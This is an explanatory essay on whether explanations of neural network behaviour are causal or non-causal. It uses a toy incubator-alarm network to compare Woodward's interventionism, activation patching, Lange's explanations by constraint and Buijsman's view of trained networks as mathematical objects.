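# Non-causal explanations of deep neural networks

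## Neural networks and the causal account of explanation

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a computer tunes on examples until the function can do a task such as naming the animal in a photograph. People usually explain a network's behavior by citing causes, such as a feature of the input, a component inside the network, or a batch of bad training examples. A non-causal explanation relies on something else, such as a theorem that holds for every network of a certain kind or a statistical property that large networks share. Until recently most philosophers of science assumed that all explanation was causal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, a number of them now reject that assumption.

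An invented example shows the difference between causal and non-causal explanation. A hospital uses a tiny network to sound an alarm when an incubator is too hot or too cold, but the alarm stays silent while one incubator sits three degrees below its target. An engineer traces the failure to one of the network's two internal units, which outputs zero whatever the temperature. She repairs the unit and the alarm works. A colleague instead explains the failure by pointing out that, with only one working unit, the network's output can rise or fall with temperature but cannot switch from one to the other. No values for the remaining parameters would therefore have made the alarm sound at both extremes and stay quiet in between.

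Both answers are true of the same network. From the engineer's answer, you can learn what to fix and why the network misses cold incubators in particular. Her colleague's answer applies to every network with one working unit, but it doesn't specify which mistake such a network will make. The question is whether his answer explains the failure or only describes a limit that the failure falls under, and, if it does explain the failure, whether it does so by some means other than citing causes.

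### How a network computes and learns

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input, so the network is a composition of functions. Each layer consists of units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function, called the activation function, to the sum. Without activation functions, the layers together would be equivalent to a single linear function. A common activation function, ReLU, returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The width of a layer is the number of units in it, and the depth of a network is the number of layers.

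The incubator network has one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) of width two. Its input *x* is the number of degrees above target, so *x* is negative when the incubator is below target.

> h₁ = max(0, x)
> h₂ = max(0, −x)
> score = h₁ + h₂ − 2

The alarm sounds when the score is above zero. At *x* = 3 the score is 3 + 0 − 2 = 1, and at *x* = −3 it is 0 + 3 − 2 = 1, so the alarm sounds both times. At *x* = 1 the score is −1 and the alarm stays quiet. In the broken version, the weight into the second unit is 0 instead of −1, so h₂ is zero for every input, and at *x* = −3 the score is −2.

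The colleague's claim has a short proof. With only one working unit, *x* reaches the score through a single chain of functions that never reverse direction, so the score never reverses direction as *x* increases. Correct behaviour requires a score above zero at −3, at or below zero at 0, and above zero again at 3, so the score must fall and then rise. A network with one working unit therefore cannot behave correctly, whatever its weights.

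In practice, a training procedure sets the weights. It uses a loss function to measure how wrong the network is on each example, then adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose the weight into the second unit starts at −0.5 and one training example is *x* = −3 with a desired score of 1. The unit outputs 1.5, the score is −0.5, and the squared error is (−0.5 − 1)² = 2.25. The gradient (the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes) is 9, so a step of size 0.05 moves the weight down by 0.45, to −0.95. The loss on that example drops to about 0.02. This network has a dead unit because the weight into that unit started at exactly zero, which makes the sum entering the unit zero for every input. Software conventionally treats the slope of ReLU as zero there, so the gradient is zero on every example and training never moves the weight.

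Developers reduce a network's loss on the training examples so that it will also be accurate on new ones. They hold back some of the data from training as a test set, and the network generalises if it is accurate on these examples too.

### Which question is it?

In *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, Räz (2024) takes an explanation to be, as a first approximation, an answer to a why-question. If a window shatters because somebody threw a rock at it, the shattering is the explanandum (the thing to be explained) and the throwing of the rock is the explanans (the thing that explains it). Not every true and well-supported account contains an explanans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a bird guidebook, whose entry on a species can be accurate without explaining anything a biologist wants to know about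 it.

Räz proposes sorting explanations of machine learning by which part of the learning set-up needs explaining and which part supplies the explanation. This separates questions that are easy to confuse. "Why did the alarm stay silent at −3?" is about a single output, and the trained network is enough to answer it, since the dead unit can be found there. "Why did the network learn a function that ignores the cold?" is about the whole relation between inputs and outputs. The engineer can't answer that from the finished weights alone. She also needs the training procedure, including the fact that one weight started at zero.

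Other questions concern deep networks in general. Many have far more adjustable weights than training examples, which should let them memorise the training set and fail on other data, and yet they generalise well on images, text and other kinds of data. Räz calls explanations of such general facts theoretical, and in 2024 he saw promising proposals for explaining this one but no satisfactory answer. He suspects that the eventual explanation will be statistical because the facts to be explained are statistical, namely a network's test accuracy and how often networks reach a good one. He also counts as theoretical the results on expressivity, which concern the functions a class of networks can compute. The colleague's argument about one-unit networks falls into this category.

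Räz holds that some explanations are structural, statistical or mathematical rather than causal, but his classification does not identify which ones. A general explanation can still be causal. For example, an experimenter can train a hundred wide networks and a hundred narrow ones and compare them, which looks a lot like finding out what width causes.

### Why a valid derivation need not explain

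The obvious defense of the colleague is that he derived the failure, and that explaining something means deriving it from general principles. Carl Gustav Hempel built the most influential twentieth-century theory of explanation on roughly this idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his deductive-nomological model requires that a statement of what is being explained follow logically from the sentences that explain it, that those sentences be true, and that at least one of them be a law of nature without which the derivation would fail. A derivation of the future position of Mars from Newton's laws, the relevant masses and the planet's present position and velocity meets all of these conditions. It shows that the outcome was to be expected, and Hempel thought understanding consisted in that.

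The flagpole example raises a problem for the model. You can use trigonometry to deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height and the angle of the sun, and this seems to explain the shadow's length. But Schuster and Boge (2025) point out in *How can we trust opaque systems?* that the same trigonometry lets you deduce the pole's height from the shadow and the sun's angle. With the sun at 45 degrees, a 12-metre shadow implies a 12-metre pole, but nobody thinks the pole is 12 metres tall because of its shadow. The same problem arises for the incubator network. If the working network gives a score of 1 and you know the incubator is hot, it follows that *x* = 3, but the score plainly does not explain the temperature.

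This direction problem matters a good deal for explanations that cite mathematics, because mathematical derivations often work equally well in both directions. Hempel's model also has trouble with irrelevant premises. Suppose a man takes birth control pills, and no man who takes them becomes pregnant. It follows that he will not become pregnant, but the pills don't explain why.

### Woodward's interventions

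Correlation does no better than deduction. When the needle of a barometer drops, a storm often follows, and the pattern is stable enough to plan a day around. The needle doesn't cause the storm. Falling air pressure causes both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses this case to introduce a distinction due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, between observing that a variable has some value and setting it to that value. In symbols, with *X* for the needle and *Y* for the storm,

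> P(Y | X = x) ≠ P(Y), but P(Y | do(X = x)) = P(Y).

Seeing the needle low changes the probability of a storm. Forcing it low with a finger leaves the probability where it was.

The philosopher James Woodward built an account of causation and causal explanation on this difference. Roughly, *X* causes *Y* if some possible intervention on *X* would change *Y* or its probability. Everything then depends on what counts as an intervention, because a careless manipulation can mislead as badly as a correlation can. Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock set four conditions, which in plain words come to this:

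- The intervention alone fixes the value of *X*, and cuts *X* off from its usual causes.
- It does not act on *Y* by some route that bypasses *X*. (Handing a patient an inert drug may speed recovery through the patient's expectations, which tells you nothing about the drug.)
- It does not itself result from anything that affects *Y* by another route. An experimenter who checks the air pressure before deciding where to put the needle breaks this rule, and will find that "her" needle settings predict storms.
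- It leaves the other causes of *Y* as they were, apart from those that lie on the path through *X*.

The conditions are stated in causal terms, so they can't reduce causation to something non-causal. But the account isn't viciously circular, because one can check whether a manipulation meets the conditions without already knowing whether *X* causes *Y*.

On this view, a causal explanation of an outcome needs a generalisation that holds under at least some interventions, together with the actual starting conditions. The two must show how the outcome would have differed had those conditions been different, and so answer what Woodward calls what-if-things-had-been-different questions. The generalisation need not be a law of nature. Hooke's law fails when a spring is stretched too far, but it can still explain the force at moderate extensions. The account also handles the cases above. Sawing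 a metre off the flagpole shortens its shadow, but lengthening the shadow by holding up a board at its tip leaves the pole unchanged. The man's pills don't explain why he isn't pregnant, because he would not become pregnant if he stopped taking them.

On mechanistic accounts, explaining a phenomenon requires describing the parts of the system that produces it, what each part does, and how their organisation leads step by step from input to output. This is more than identifying a cause. A drug trial, for example, can establish that a drug cures a disease without identifying a mechanism in this sense.

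Woodward's interventionist account leaves room for explanations that aren't causal, whereas Michael Strevens, who has a rival theory, holds that all explanation is causal in at least an extended sense. Among philosophers who accept non-causal explanations, Marc Lange appeals to constraints stronger than causal laws. Others keep Woodward's idea that explanations answer what-if questions but drop the requirement of an intervention.

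### Intervening inside a network

Neural networks suit Woodward's account unusually well. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) observe that researchers can intervene on a network at any point, as precisely as they like, and repeat the experiment exactly. Few biologists have this much control over a cell. Mechanistic interpretability uses this control to find the internal parts that produce a network's behaviour and test them by intervention, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi make causal-mechanistic explanation part of the field's definition.

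Its basic experiment is activation patching. An activation is the value an internal part of the network takes during one run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the procedure with a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on a similar prompt, "The Louvre is in", and saves its activations. She then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one activation with the saved value, and checks how the model's scores for "Rome" and "Paris" change. She repeats this for every activation of interest. *PatchLens* (2026) classes the method as causal mediation analysis because it sets an intermediate variable to the value that variable would have had under a different input.

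Patching does well on the four conditions. Overwriting an activation cuts it off from the earlier layers, the copied value can affect the output only through the activation it replaces, the value comes from a separate run, and everything off that path stays unchanged.

The incubator network shows what patching adds to correlation. We add a third hidden unit, h₃ = max(0, −x), with zero weight into the score. It equals h₂ on every input, so the two units' activations indicate cold equally well. We then copy activations one at a time from a clean run at *x* = −3, where the score is 1, into a corrupted run at *x* = −1, where it is −1. The last column gives the patch score, the share of the gap between the two runs that the patch closes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a value near 1 as recovery of most of the clean behaviour and a value near 0 as little effect.

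| Unit patched | Value at −1 | Value copied from −3 | Network's score afterwards | Patch score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| h₁ | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| h₂ | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| h₃ | 1 | 3 | −1 | 0 |

The third unit is like a barometer. It carries information about cold, but the network doesn't use that information. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the same distinction. They say that for an activation to represent something, it must correlate with that thing and the network must use it, so that removing the information would hurt performance.

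In the first row, the unit h₁ gets a patch score of 0, even though the network would miss every hot incubator without it. Both runs were cold, so h₁ did not differ between them. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching traces only the difference between the two inputs, and that its results don't extend beyond the inputs tested.

The direction of copying matters too. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run (noising) tests whether it is necessary. If a later component needs both A and B, denoising A alone does nothing, but noising A alone breaks the behaviour. If either A or B is enough, denoising A alone restores the behaviour, but noising A alone does nothing. Language models contain cases of the second kind. When researchers knock out certain attention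 heads (the parts that move information between word positions), backup heads take over, and in one set of experiments they restored about 70 per cent of the lost effect. A researcher who ran only the noising test would therefore underestimate the importance of the original heads.

Researchers can reduce these practical difficulties by varying the inputs, patching in both directions, and checking candidate circuits (groups of components that together produce a behaviour) on fresh examples. More patching could identify the dead unit in any monitor that somebody builds and runs. But it would not give the engineer a claim as general as her colleague's, which also covers all the weights that nobody will ever try.

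## What makes an explanation non-causal

A causal claim can apply widely. "Smoking causes cancer" covers even people whom nobody will ever examine, so the wide reach of the colleague's claim does not make it non-causal. Philosophers usually debate what makes an explanation non-causal using cases far simpler than a network, and two of these cases come up often.

### Strawberries and bridges

A mother tries to divide 23 strawberries equally among her three children without cutting any, and she fails. Lange (2013), in *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?*, holds that the fact that 23 is not divisible by 3 explains both why she failed this time and why she fails every time, however she goes about it.

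The other case comes from the Prussian city of Königsberg, where in 1735 seven bridges joined four land masses. Nobody had managed to walk a route that crossed every bridge exactly once, and the mathematician Leonhard Euler worked out why. We can draw each land mass as a point and each bridge as a line between two points. The degree of a point is the number of lines that meet there. The central island had degree 5, and the north bank, the south bank and the land to the east each had degree 3.

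Whenever a walker passes through a land mass, she arrives by one bridge and leaves by another, so she uses its bridges in pairs. If the land mass has an odd number of bridges, one is left unpaired, and her walk must start or end there. A walk has only one start and one end, so at most two land masses can have an odd number of bridges. Euler's full condition is that the walk is possible exactly when all the land masses are connected and either zero or two of them have an odd number of bridges. Königsberg had four land masses with an odd number of bridges, so the walk was impossible there.

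### When the mathematics does the explaining

Most explanations in physics contain mathematics, so containing mathematics doesn't make an explanation non-causal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* gives the example of Halley's comet. You need mathematics to explain why its orbit takes 75 years, but the mathematics is used to keep track of causes.

Lange's own example is the electric field around a long, straight, evenly charged wire. At distance *r* the field has strength 2λ/*r*, where λ is the charge per unit of length. To derive this, a physicist takes the contribution of each short piece of wire from Coulomb's law and adds up all the pieces:

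> E = (λ/r) ∫ cos θ dθ, with θ running from −π/2 to π/2, which gives E = 2λ/r

The derivation would fail without the mathematical fact that the integral equals 2, but it explains by describing what produces the field and how the contributions combine, so Lange classes it as an ordinary causal explanation. The engineer's trace of the dead unit is similar, because its arithmetic describes how a fault in the unit led to the alarm's silence.

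Cicadas are harder to classify. Some species emerge from the ground every 13 or 17 years, and biologists have suggested that these prime-numbered cycles protect them from predators that also appear periodically. A 12-year cicada meets a 4-year predator every 12 years, but a 13-year cicada meets it only every 52. The philosopher Alan Baker took this to be a mathematical explanation of why cicada cycles are prime. Lange disagrees, because the full explanation is that natural selection favoured prime cycles, which is causal history. He thinks mathematics explains only the narrower fact that cicadas with prime cycles tend to suffer less from periodic predators. Andersen argues more generally, in *Complements, Not Competitors*, that specifying the explanandum more finely often reveals causal and non-causal explanations side by side. Someone who claims to have a mathematical explanation of "why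 the network fails" should therefore first say which fact about the failure it explains.

### Necessity stronger than causal law

Lange argues that a causal explanation need not cite any causes and that a non-causal one can. If a body moves at constant speed because no forces act on it, the explanation is causal although it names no cause. The explanation of why Mother fails to divide 23 strawberries evenly among three children is non-causal, although it cites the number of strawberries. That number is a cause of her failure, at least by Woodward's standard, since giving her one more would change the outcome.

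For Lange, whether an explanation is non-causal depends on how it works. When we ask why someone couldn't share 23 strawberries evenly among three children, we take the 23 and the three as given, because they define the task. Arithmetic then makes failure more strictly inevitable than any causal law could. A dropped cup might float under different laws of physics, but 23 strawberries would still not divide evenly among three children.

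One might object that these explanations depend on unstated causal facts. Bridges stay in place while people walk over them, and strawberries don't multiply as Mother hands them out, but mathematics doesn't guarantee either fact. Lange replies that we already assume these facts when we ask the question. If a bridge fell down halfway through a walk, the walk would no longer count as an attempt to cross that arrangement of bridges.

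By his criterion, a non-causal explanation can use only facts more necessary than ordinary causal laws and conditions that define the arrangement or task in question. This excludes some bad explanations, such as the claim that planets move in ellipses because, for every point on an orbit, the distances to two fixed points add up to the same total, and any such curve is an ellipse. The mathematics is correct, but the constant total is neither more necessary than a causal law nor part of what it means to be a planetary orbit, so it doesn't explain why the orbits are ellipses.

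Lange does allow some laws of nature into these explanations. His example is the double pendulum, one pendulum hung from the weight of another, which has at least four positions where it will stay at rest if you place it there. A physicist can find them by writing down the forces on the two weights and solving for the positions where they cancel. That is a causal explanation. The other route ignores the particular forces. Two angles fix the pendulum's position, and each angle comes back to its starting value after a full turn, so the possible positions form the surface of a doughnut. Treat the potential energy at each position as a height. Leaving aside some degenerate landscapes, the heights on a doughnut must satisfy

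> number of minima − number of saddle points + number of maxima = 0

The energy has at least one minimum and one maximum, so there are at least two saddle points and at least four resting positions in all. The same argument covers double pendulums with lopsided weights or extra springs. It relies on Newton's second law to show that the pendulum stays put where the energy is flat. But Lange regards that law as part of the framework for all forces, since it would still have held if gravity had faded with the cube of the distance. He adds that working out the forces on two very different double pendulums separately would make it look like a coincidence that both have at least four resting positions.

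The colleague's argument resembles the doughnut argument. It covers one-unit networks whose weights have nothing in common, and it shows that their shared failure is no coincidence. Lange calls this type of explanation an "explanation by constraint." His later paper, *Explanations by Constraint*, describes a constraint as a principle that limits which kinds of causes are possible and would still hold if the ordinary causal laws were different.

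The weak point in Lange's account is the clause about what defines the task. Suppose the question is why *this* network, with exactly these weights, stayed silent at −3. If the weights are part of the task, the silence follows necessarily from arithmetic, and the engineer's causal trace becomes, word for word, a mathematical explanation. Lange accepts that context determines what is taken for granted in a question, but with networks it is unusually easy to take everything for granted. Craver and Povich, in *The Directionality of Distinctively Mathematical Explanations*, separately object that his account fails to rule out explanations that run backwards.

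### Dependence without causes

The alternative to Lange's criterion starts from Woodward's what-if questions. In *Some Varieties of Non-Causal Explanation*, Woodward (2018) explores several ways to loosen their connection to interventions. One is to allow factors on which nobody could intervene. For example, the stability of planetary orbits arguably depends on the number of dimensions of space, which no experimenter can change. Another is to allow factors that are easy to change but whose link with the outcome holds for mathematical or conceptual reasons, as in the strawberry and bridge examples. Anyone can buy another strawberry, and arithmetic is enough to work out what difference it would make. Woodward also considers dropping the what-if requirement where an explanation works by showing that details are irrelevant, as minimal model explanations do. Alexander Reutlinger has proposed a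 similar extension of the what-if approach, which Grimsley describes in *Causal and Non-Causal Explanations of Artificial Intelligence* as a single counterfactual theory with causal and non-causal variants.

Jansson and Saatsi (2019), in *Explanatory Abstractions*, apply the idea to Mother. She could have succeeded with one strawberry more or two fewer, and they think the explanatory power comes entirely from information of this sort. To support this, they vary how much of that information we have. Suppose we know only that an attempt with 23 strawberries must fail, but not which numbers would work. They doubt that we then have any explanation. Learning that 24 would work gives us a thin explanation, and learning the general rule about multiples of three gives us a good one. The failure is equally independent of the physics of strawberries in all three cases, so this independence can't be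 what makes the explanation better.

We can treat the bridges in the same way. Removing any one of the seven would leave only two land masses with an odd number of bridges, so the walk would become possible. Adding an eighth bridge between any two land masses would also make it possible.

This account therefore agrees with Lange's that the explanation is non-causal in both cases, but the two accounts disagree about exhaustive checks. Suppose a computer checks all 5,040 orders in which one could try to cross seven bridges and finds that none works. The result is as necessary as Euler's theorem, so it seems to satisfy Lange's criterion. But a town planner could not use it to work out what to build, and by Jansson and Saatsi's standard it explains little or nothing. Their standard seems better here, because an engineer who had only an exhaustive check of her network's failures would reasonably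 go on asking why the network fails.

### If 23 were divisible by 3

Jansson and Saatsi vary the number of strawberries but keep the arithmetic fixed. If explanation always involves dependence, one might expect Mother's failure to depend on the arithmetic too, so that she would have succeeded if 23 had been divisible by 3. This conditional is problematic because 23 could not possibly have been divisible by 3.

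On the usual theory of counterfactuals, "if A were true, B would be true" holds when B is true in the possible worlds most like ours in which A is true. But 23 is not divisible by 3 in any possible world, so the theory makes both "had 23 been divisible by 3, she would have succeeded" and "had 23 been divisible by 3, she would have failed" trivially true. If both are true, we can't use either to work out what her failure depends on.

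Sam Baron, Mark Colyvan and David Ripley reply by allowing impossible worlds. As Buijsman (2026) explains in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, they count the conditional as true when some world where A and B both hold, possible or not, is more similar to ours than any world where A holds and B doesn't. In the most similar world where 3 divides 23, Mother presumably has the same strawberries and the same children, and shares out the strawberries successfully. For her to fail there, something else would have to change too (perhaps she drops the bowl). So it is true that she would succeed if 3 divided 23 and false that she would fail, and the dependence is no longer trivial.

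This depends on being able to rank impossible worlds. If 3 divided 23 and still divided 24, it should also divide the difference between them, which is 1. Arithmetical facts are so tightly connected that we have to choose which ones to hold fixed, and a sceptic may suspect that we choose whichever ones suit the explanation we already believe. Many explanations of networks can avoid this problem. The colleague can say what would have been possible with two working units, because a second working unit is itself possible. He would need impossible worlds only if he claimed that the failure also depends on the theorem itself.

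### Lewis and Skow

Some philosophers think that Lange and his critics have both conceded too much. David Lewis's thesis was that "to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history", and how much this covers depends on how broadly one reads "some information". Skow, in *Are There Non-Causal Explanations (of Particular Events)?*, reads it very broadly. Suppose a window breaks and only Huey, Dewey and Louie could have thrown the rock. If you learn that it wasn't Dewey, you have part of a causal explanation, even though you don't yet know who threw it. Skow also includes information about what it would have taken for something else to happen. If the water on a stove is at 80 degrees because the knob is halfway round, you understand more when you know the temperature for every position of the knob.

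Many supposed counterexamples look causal by this standard, and some are mistaken anyway. Peter Railton and Lewis discussed a collapsing star that stops shrinking, supposedly because the laws of physics allow no smaller state. Skow points out that there are always smaller states. The star stops because its outward pressure balances gravity, and this explanation is causal.

Skow also challenges Peter Lipton's explanation of why, when sticks are thrown spinning into the air, more of them are near the horizontal than near the vertical at any moment. Lipton's explanation is that a stick can point in many horizontal directions but only two vertical ones. Skow replies that this works only if the sticks' motion doesn't favour any direction, which is a fact about dynamics. Lange has the same worry. If every stick were spinning about a horizontal axis, it would be vertical as often as horizontal,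 and counting directions would give the wrong answer. An explanation based on how most settings of a network's weights behave needs the same scrutiny, because training might favour some settings over others.

Theorems are the main test for Skow's view. At this moment, two points on exactly opposite sides of the earth have the same temperature and the same air pressure. The Borsuk–Ulam theorem guarantees this, given that both quantities vary continuously over the surface. Skow admits that the theorem doesn't rule out any particular causal history, but it shows that nothing could have prevented the match, and he counts that as causal information. By the same reasoning, arithmetic shows that nothing could have prevented Mother's failure, and Euler's condition shows the same about the failure of the walkers of Königsberg.

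Lange would say that this counts too many explanations as causal. Every truth carries *some* information about causes (if the cat is on the mat, its being elsewhere has caused nothing), so the question is whether a fact explains because it carries that information. He argues that the arithmetic would apply even in a world without causal processes. Skow considers a similar objection to a different example, in which a law of nature forbids a body to cross a boundary. He answers that he can't separate the claim that the law required the body to stop from the claim that nothing could have prevented it from stopping. Lange seems to have the stronger argument, because the separation looks easier with the strawberries, where 23 things can't be split into three equal groups whether or not anybody is there to split them.

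Skow's second defence is harder to dismiss. In *Levels of Reasons and Causal Explanation*, Skow (2017) argues that the reasons why an event happened are its causes. (He makes an exception for grounds, the facts that make up an event instead of bringing it about. A rise in the average energy of a room's molecules, for example, constitutes the rise in its temperature.) On this view, laws and theorems answer a follow-up question about why a cause was a reason for its effect. If a rock dropped from one metre lands at about 4.4 metres per second, the reason is the one-metre drop, and the law connecting height with speed tells us why that drop is a reason for that speed. We often mention both at once because a helpful speaker anticipates the follow-up question.

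On Skow's theory, Mother's 23 strawberries and three children are the reasons she failed, and the arithmetic is the reason those numbers mattered. At Königsberg, the layout of the bridges is the reason, and Euler's condition is why it is one. For the incubator, the engineer gives the reason, which is the dead unit, and her colleague explains why losing one unit was enough to make correct behaviour impossible. This division is attractive, but Skow's theory concerns particular events. The question "Why can no network with one working unit do this job?" is not about an event, and the theorem seems to answer it directly.

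| Explanation | Lange's criterion | Extended counterfactual account | Lewis and Skow's view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mother failed because 3 does not divide 23 | Non-causal | Non-causal, given what other numbers would do | Causal: the numbers are causes, and nothing could have prevented the failure |
| The walkers failed because four land masses had odd degree | Non-causal | Non-causal, given what other layouts would do | Causal, for the same reasons |
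| The walkers failed because none of the 5,040 orders works | Non-causal | Little or no explanation | Causal, since it shows the failure was unpreventable |
| The field near this wire is 2λ/r because of how its charges contribute | Causal | Causal | Causal |

### Constraints that are causes

The word "constraint" can make an explanation sound non-causal when it isn't. Ross (2023), in *Causal Constraints in the Life and Social Sciences*, argues that some constraints are causes and provide a distinct type of causal explanation. She uses the word more broadly than Lange, for a relatively fixed factor that limits which outcomes a system can have and does not trigger any one of them. Her classification has three kinds:

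- **Law-based constraints** come from empirical laws. If a blood vessel is half as wide, it resists the flow of blood 16 times as much, which limits how narrow vessels can be. Nobody can intervene on the law itself, so Ross counts the constraint as non-causal.
- **Mathematical constraints** include the layout at Königsberg. A city can build or demolish a bridge, but mathematics alone settles what will then be possible, so this kind is non-causal too.
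- **Causal constraints** can be changed, and only observation reveals what the change would do. Breast cancer typically spreads first to the armpit because lymph vessels carry fluid there, and rerouting the vessels would alter where it spreads.

If a nurse had unplugged the incubator alarm's loudspeaker, the alarm could not have sounded at any temperature, whatever the network's weights. The unplugged loudspeaker would be an ordinary cause, even though this explanation sounds a lot like the colleague's claim. A filter that deletes certain words from a chatbot's replies is the same kind of constraint.

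### A test for explanations of networks

Four questions will sort most proposed explanations of a network.

1. **What exactly is the explanandum, and is the mathematics about it?** Grimsley notes that everyone can see how Euler's points and lines represent the city. If we ask how a classifier tells strawberries from bananas, the question is partly about fruit, and a theorem about the network's calculations may leave that part out.
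2. **What change in the explanans would have changed the explanandum?** It isn't enough that the two go together in many trained networks. Rabiza (2026), in *Topological explanations of deep neural networks*, asks for evidence of dependence, ideally from an intervention, though an argument from mathematical necessity can also supply it.
3. **How do we know the change would have that effect?** If we had to train or run networks to find out, the explanation is probably causal. If it follows by proof from a description of the network, the explanation may be non-causal.
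4. **Does the proof assume something about training, data or hardware that could have been otherwise?** If so, the explanation may be causal as a whole and only partly mathematical, as with the cicadas.

The colleague explains why no network with one working unit gets −3, 0 and 3 all right. A short proof shows that a network with a second working unit could have got all three right, and the proof does not depend on how the network was trained. His explanation is therefore non-causal on both Lange's account and the extended counterfactual account. The proof does not explain why the network was silent at −3, because a network whose only working unit responded to cold could have sounded the alarm there and missed the hot incubators.

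## Whether a trained network is a mathematical object or a physical process

Buijsman would deny that the engineer's account of the dead unit is a causal explanation, though it looks as much like one as anything does. He holds that a trained network is a mathematical object and that mathematical objects have no causes or effects, so explanations of a network's outputs are mathematical too. If he is right, the engineer and her colleague are both giving non-causal explanations.

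### Buijsman's two arguments

One argument starts from how textbooks define machine learning.

1. A learning algorithm takes examples, each an input paired with the right output, and fits a function to them.
2. The trained network is best understood as that function, or an approximation of it.
3. People who ask for an explanation of its outputs want to understand the function, not the chips that compute it.
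4. Functions are mathematical objects, so the explanation these people want is mathematical.

The other argument starts from software in general.

1. A trained network is a piece of software.
2. Software is an abstract specification. Many machines can run it, and it is not identical with any of them.
3. Abstract objects have no causes or effects.
4. So, strictly speaking, nothing in the network causes its output, although the steps of a particular run on a particular computer do cause one another.

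The second list depends mainly on the claim that software is abstract. Colburn defended the view in 1999 that software is a "concrete abstraction", but Buijsman finds it hard to see how one thing could be both concrete and abstract. He sides with later philosophers who treat a program as an abstract artifact that somebody designs for a purpose and that a machine can run correctly or incorrectly. The possibility of error is a good reason to agree with them. If a memory fault changed one of the incubator network's weights from −1 to 0, we would say that the machine was running the network incorrectly. We could not say this if the network were simply the machine, because there would be no separate network for the machine to run incorrectly.

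The claim about what people want explained is easier to resist. Someone who asks why the score is −2 at *x* = −3 is asking about a function, and arithmetic answers the question. But a nurse who asks why the alarm stayed silent at four this morning wants to know about an event in the hospital, involving the machine beside the cot. No theory of what software is can show that she is really asking about a function.

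### Signals as causes

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, take the opposite side. Their example is an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms into four grades of breast density. In clinical use, its grades matched the experts' 90 per cent of the time. To explain one of its classifications, they borrow an account of causal explanation from the philosopher Wesley Salmon. He took a causal process to be something that carries a mark, or its own structure, continuously through space and time, as a sound wave does. When two such processes meet and change each other, as when one sound wave cancels another, they interact causally. The argument then goes like this:

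1. We explain an outcome causally by citing the causal processes and interactions that led to it.
2. Feeding a mammogram into the network and carrying out each layer's operations are causal processes, and the signals between units and layers are causal interactions.
3. These processes and interactions lead to the classification.
4. So we can explain the classification causally by citing them.

Erasmus and colleagues argue that a network's size makes no difference to whether it can be explained, because a deduction with more premises is still a deduction and a mechanism with more parts is still a mechanism. Added complexity makes an explanation harder to understand, but they consider that a separate problem. They also think the explanation can normally stop at units and layers, without going down to the hardware.

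In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez rejects the claim that a network's signals are causal and calls such talk "purely analogical". The layers pass on approximations of real numbers, and numbers have no energy or momentum with which to carry a mark. The chips do contain causal processes, but Páez sees no way to match them with the mathematical operations in the hidden layers, and each run of a program may use different physical parts.

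Páez also objects to the way Erasmus and colleagues use Hempel's models. They treat a complete description of the network's weights as the law from which a classification follows. Páez replies that a law must be general, whereas this description is a list of particular facts about one artifact. They cite the training procedure and data to explain why the network is accurate, and he points out that this doesn't explain any single prediction. These objections seem right. He is less convincing when he argues that nobody can verify which weights produced an output because many different settings would produce the same output. That is a problem for someone who sees only the outputs, but an engineer with the file of weights can read them directly.

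Páez's claim about hardware also goes too far. Designers build computers so that particular physical states stand for particular digits, and a programmer can read or change the numbers in memory. Suppose a hospital installs the broken network in two incubators. The two chips use different transistors, but writing −1 over the faulty zero repairs both alarms. On Woodward's account, that is enough to make the stored weight a cause of the silence. Páez himself remarks that a counterfactual theory like Woodward's would have suited Erasmus and colleagues better, since it does not depend on physical laws or mechanisms. His criticism therefore damages a causal view based on Salmon's account but not one based on Woodward's.

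### Interventions without causes

Buijsman wants to keep most of Woodward's method too. He accepts that a network's output depends on its input, and that the function it computes depends on its training data and training procedure. For example, some facial recognition systems were much less accurate on darker-skinned faces because they were trained mainly on lighter-skinned ones. If the data had included more darker-skinned faces, the gap would have been smaller. Buijsman counts this as an explanation, but not strictly a causal one.

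To show that interventions still make sense, Buijsman goes through Woodward's four conditions and removes the word "cause". Suppose we change the weight into the incubator network's second unit from 0 to −1 on paper. We set that weight directly, so it no longer depends on the training that produced it. The change can reach the score only through the second unit, and it has no connection with the other weights. All four conditions hold, and "had the weight been −1, the score at −3 would have been 1" is algebraically true. Buijsman concludes that researchers can use structural equation models (equations stating how each variable depends on others) without claiming to have found causes.

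The easiest way to find out what would happen is usually to run the network. On Buijsman's view, the run is a physical process from which we learn a mathematical fact, much as we do when using a calculator, provided the code has no bugs and the hardware does not malfunction. Under those conditions, he and a follower of Woodward will agree about every what-if question and disagree only about whether the dependence is causal, so for everyday debugging their dispute is largely about words.

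The question matters more for sorting explanations. If every dependence inside a network is non-causal, the term "non-causal" no longer distinguishes a trace of one dead unit from a proof about every network with one working unit, and we would need another word for that difference.

### Why the output doesn't explain the input

Removing causes from an explanation brings back the direction problem. People can sometimes infer a network's training data from the trained network, but the network does not explain the data.

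Jansson and Saatsi, and separately Baron, Colyvan and Ripley, reply that the dependence is asymmetric. An input fixes the output, but many inputs could have led to the same output, so there is no single answer to what the input would have been had the output been different. Lange objects that there often is an answer once we describe the situation in enough detail. For example, if a rock broke a window, then plausibly nobody would have thrown the rock had the window not broken.

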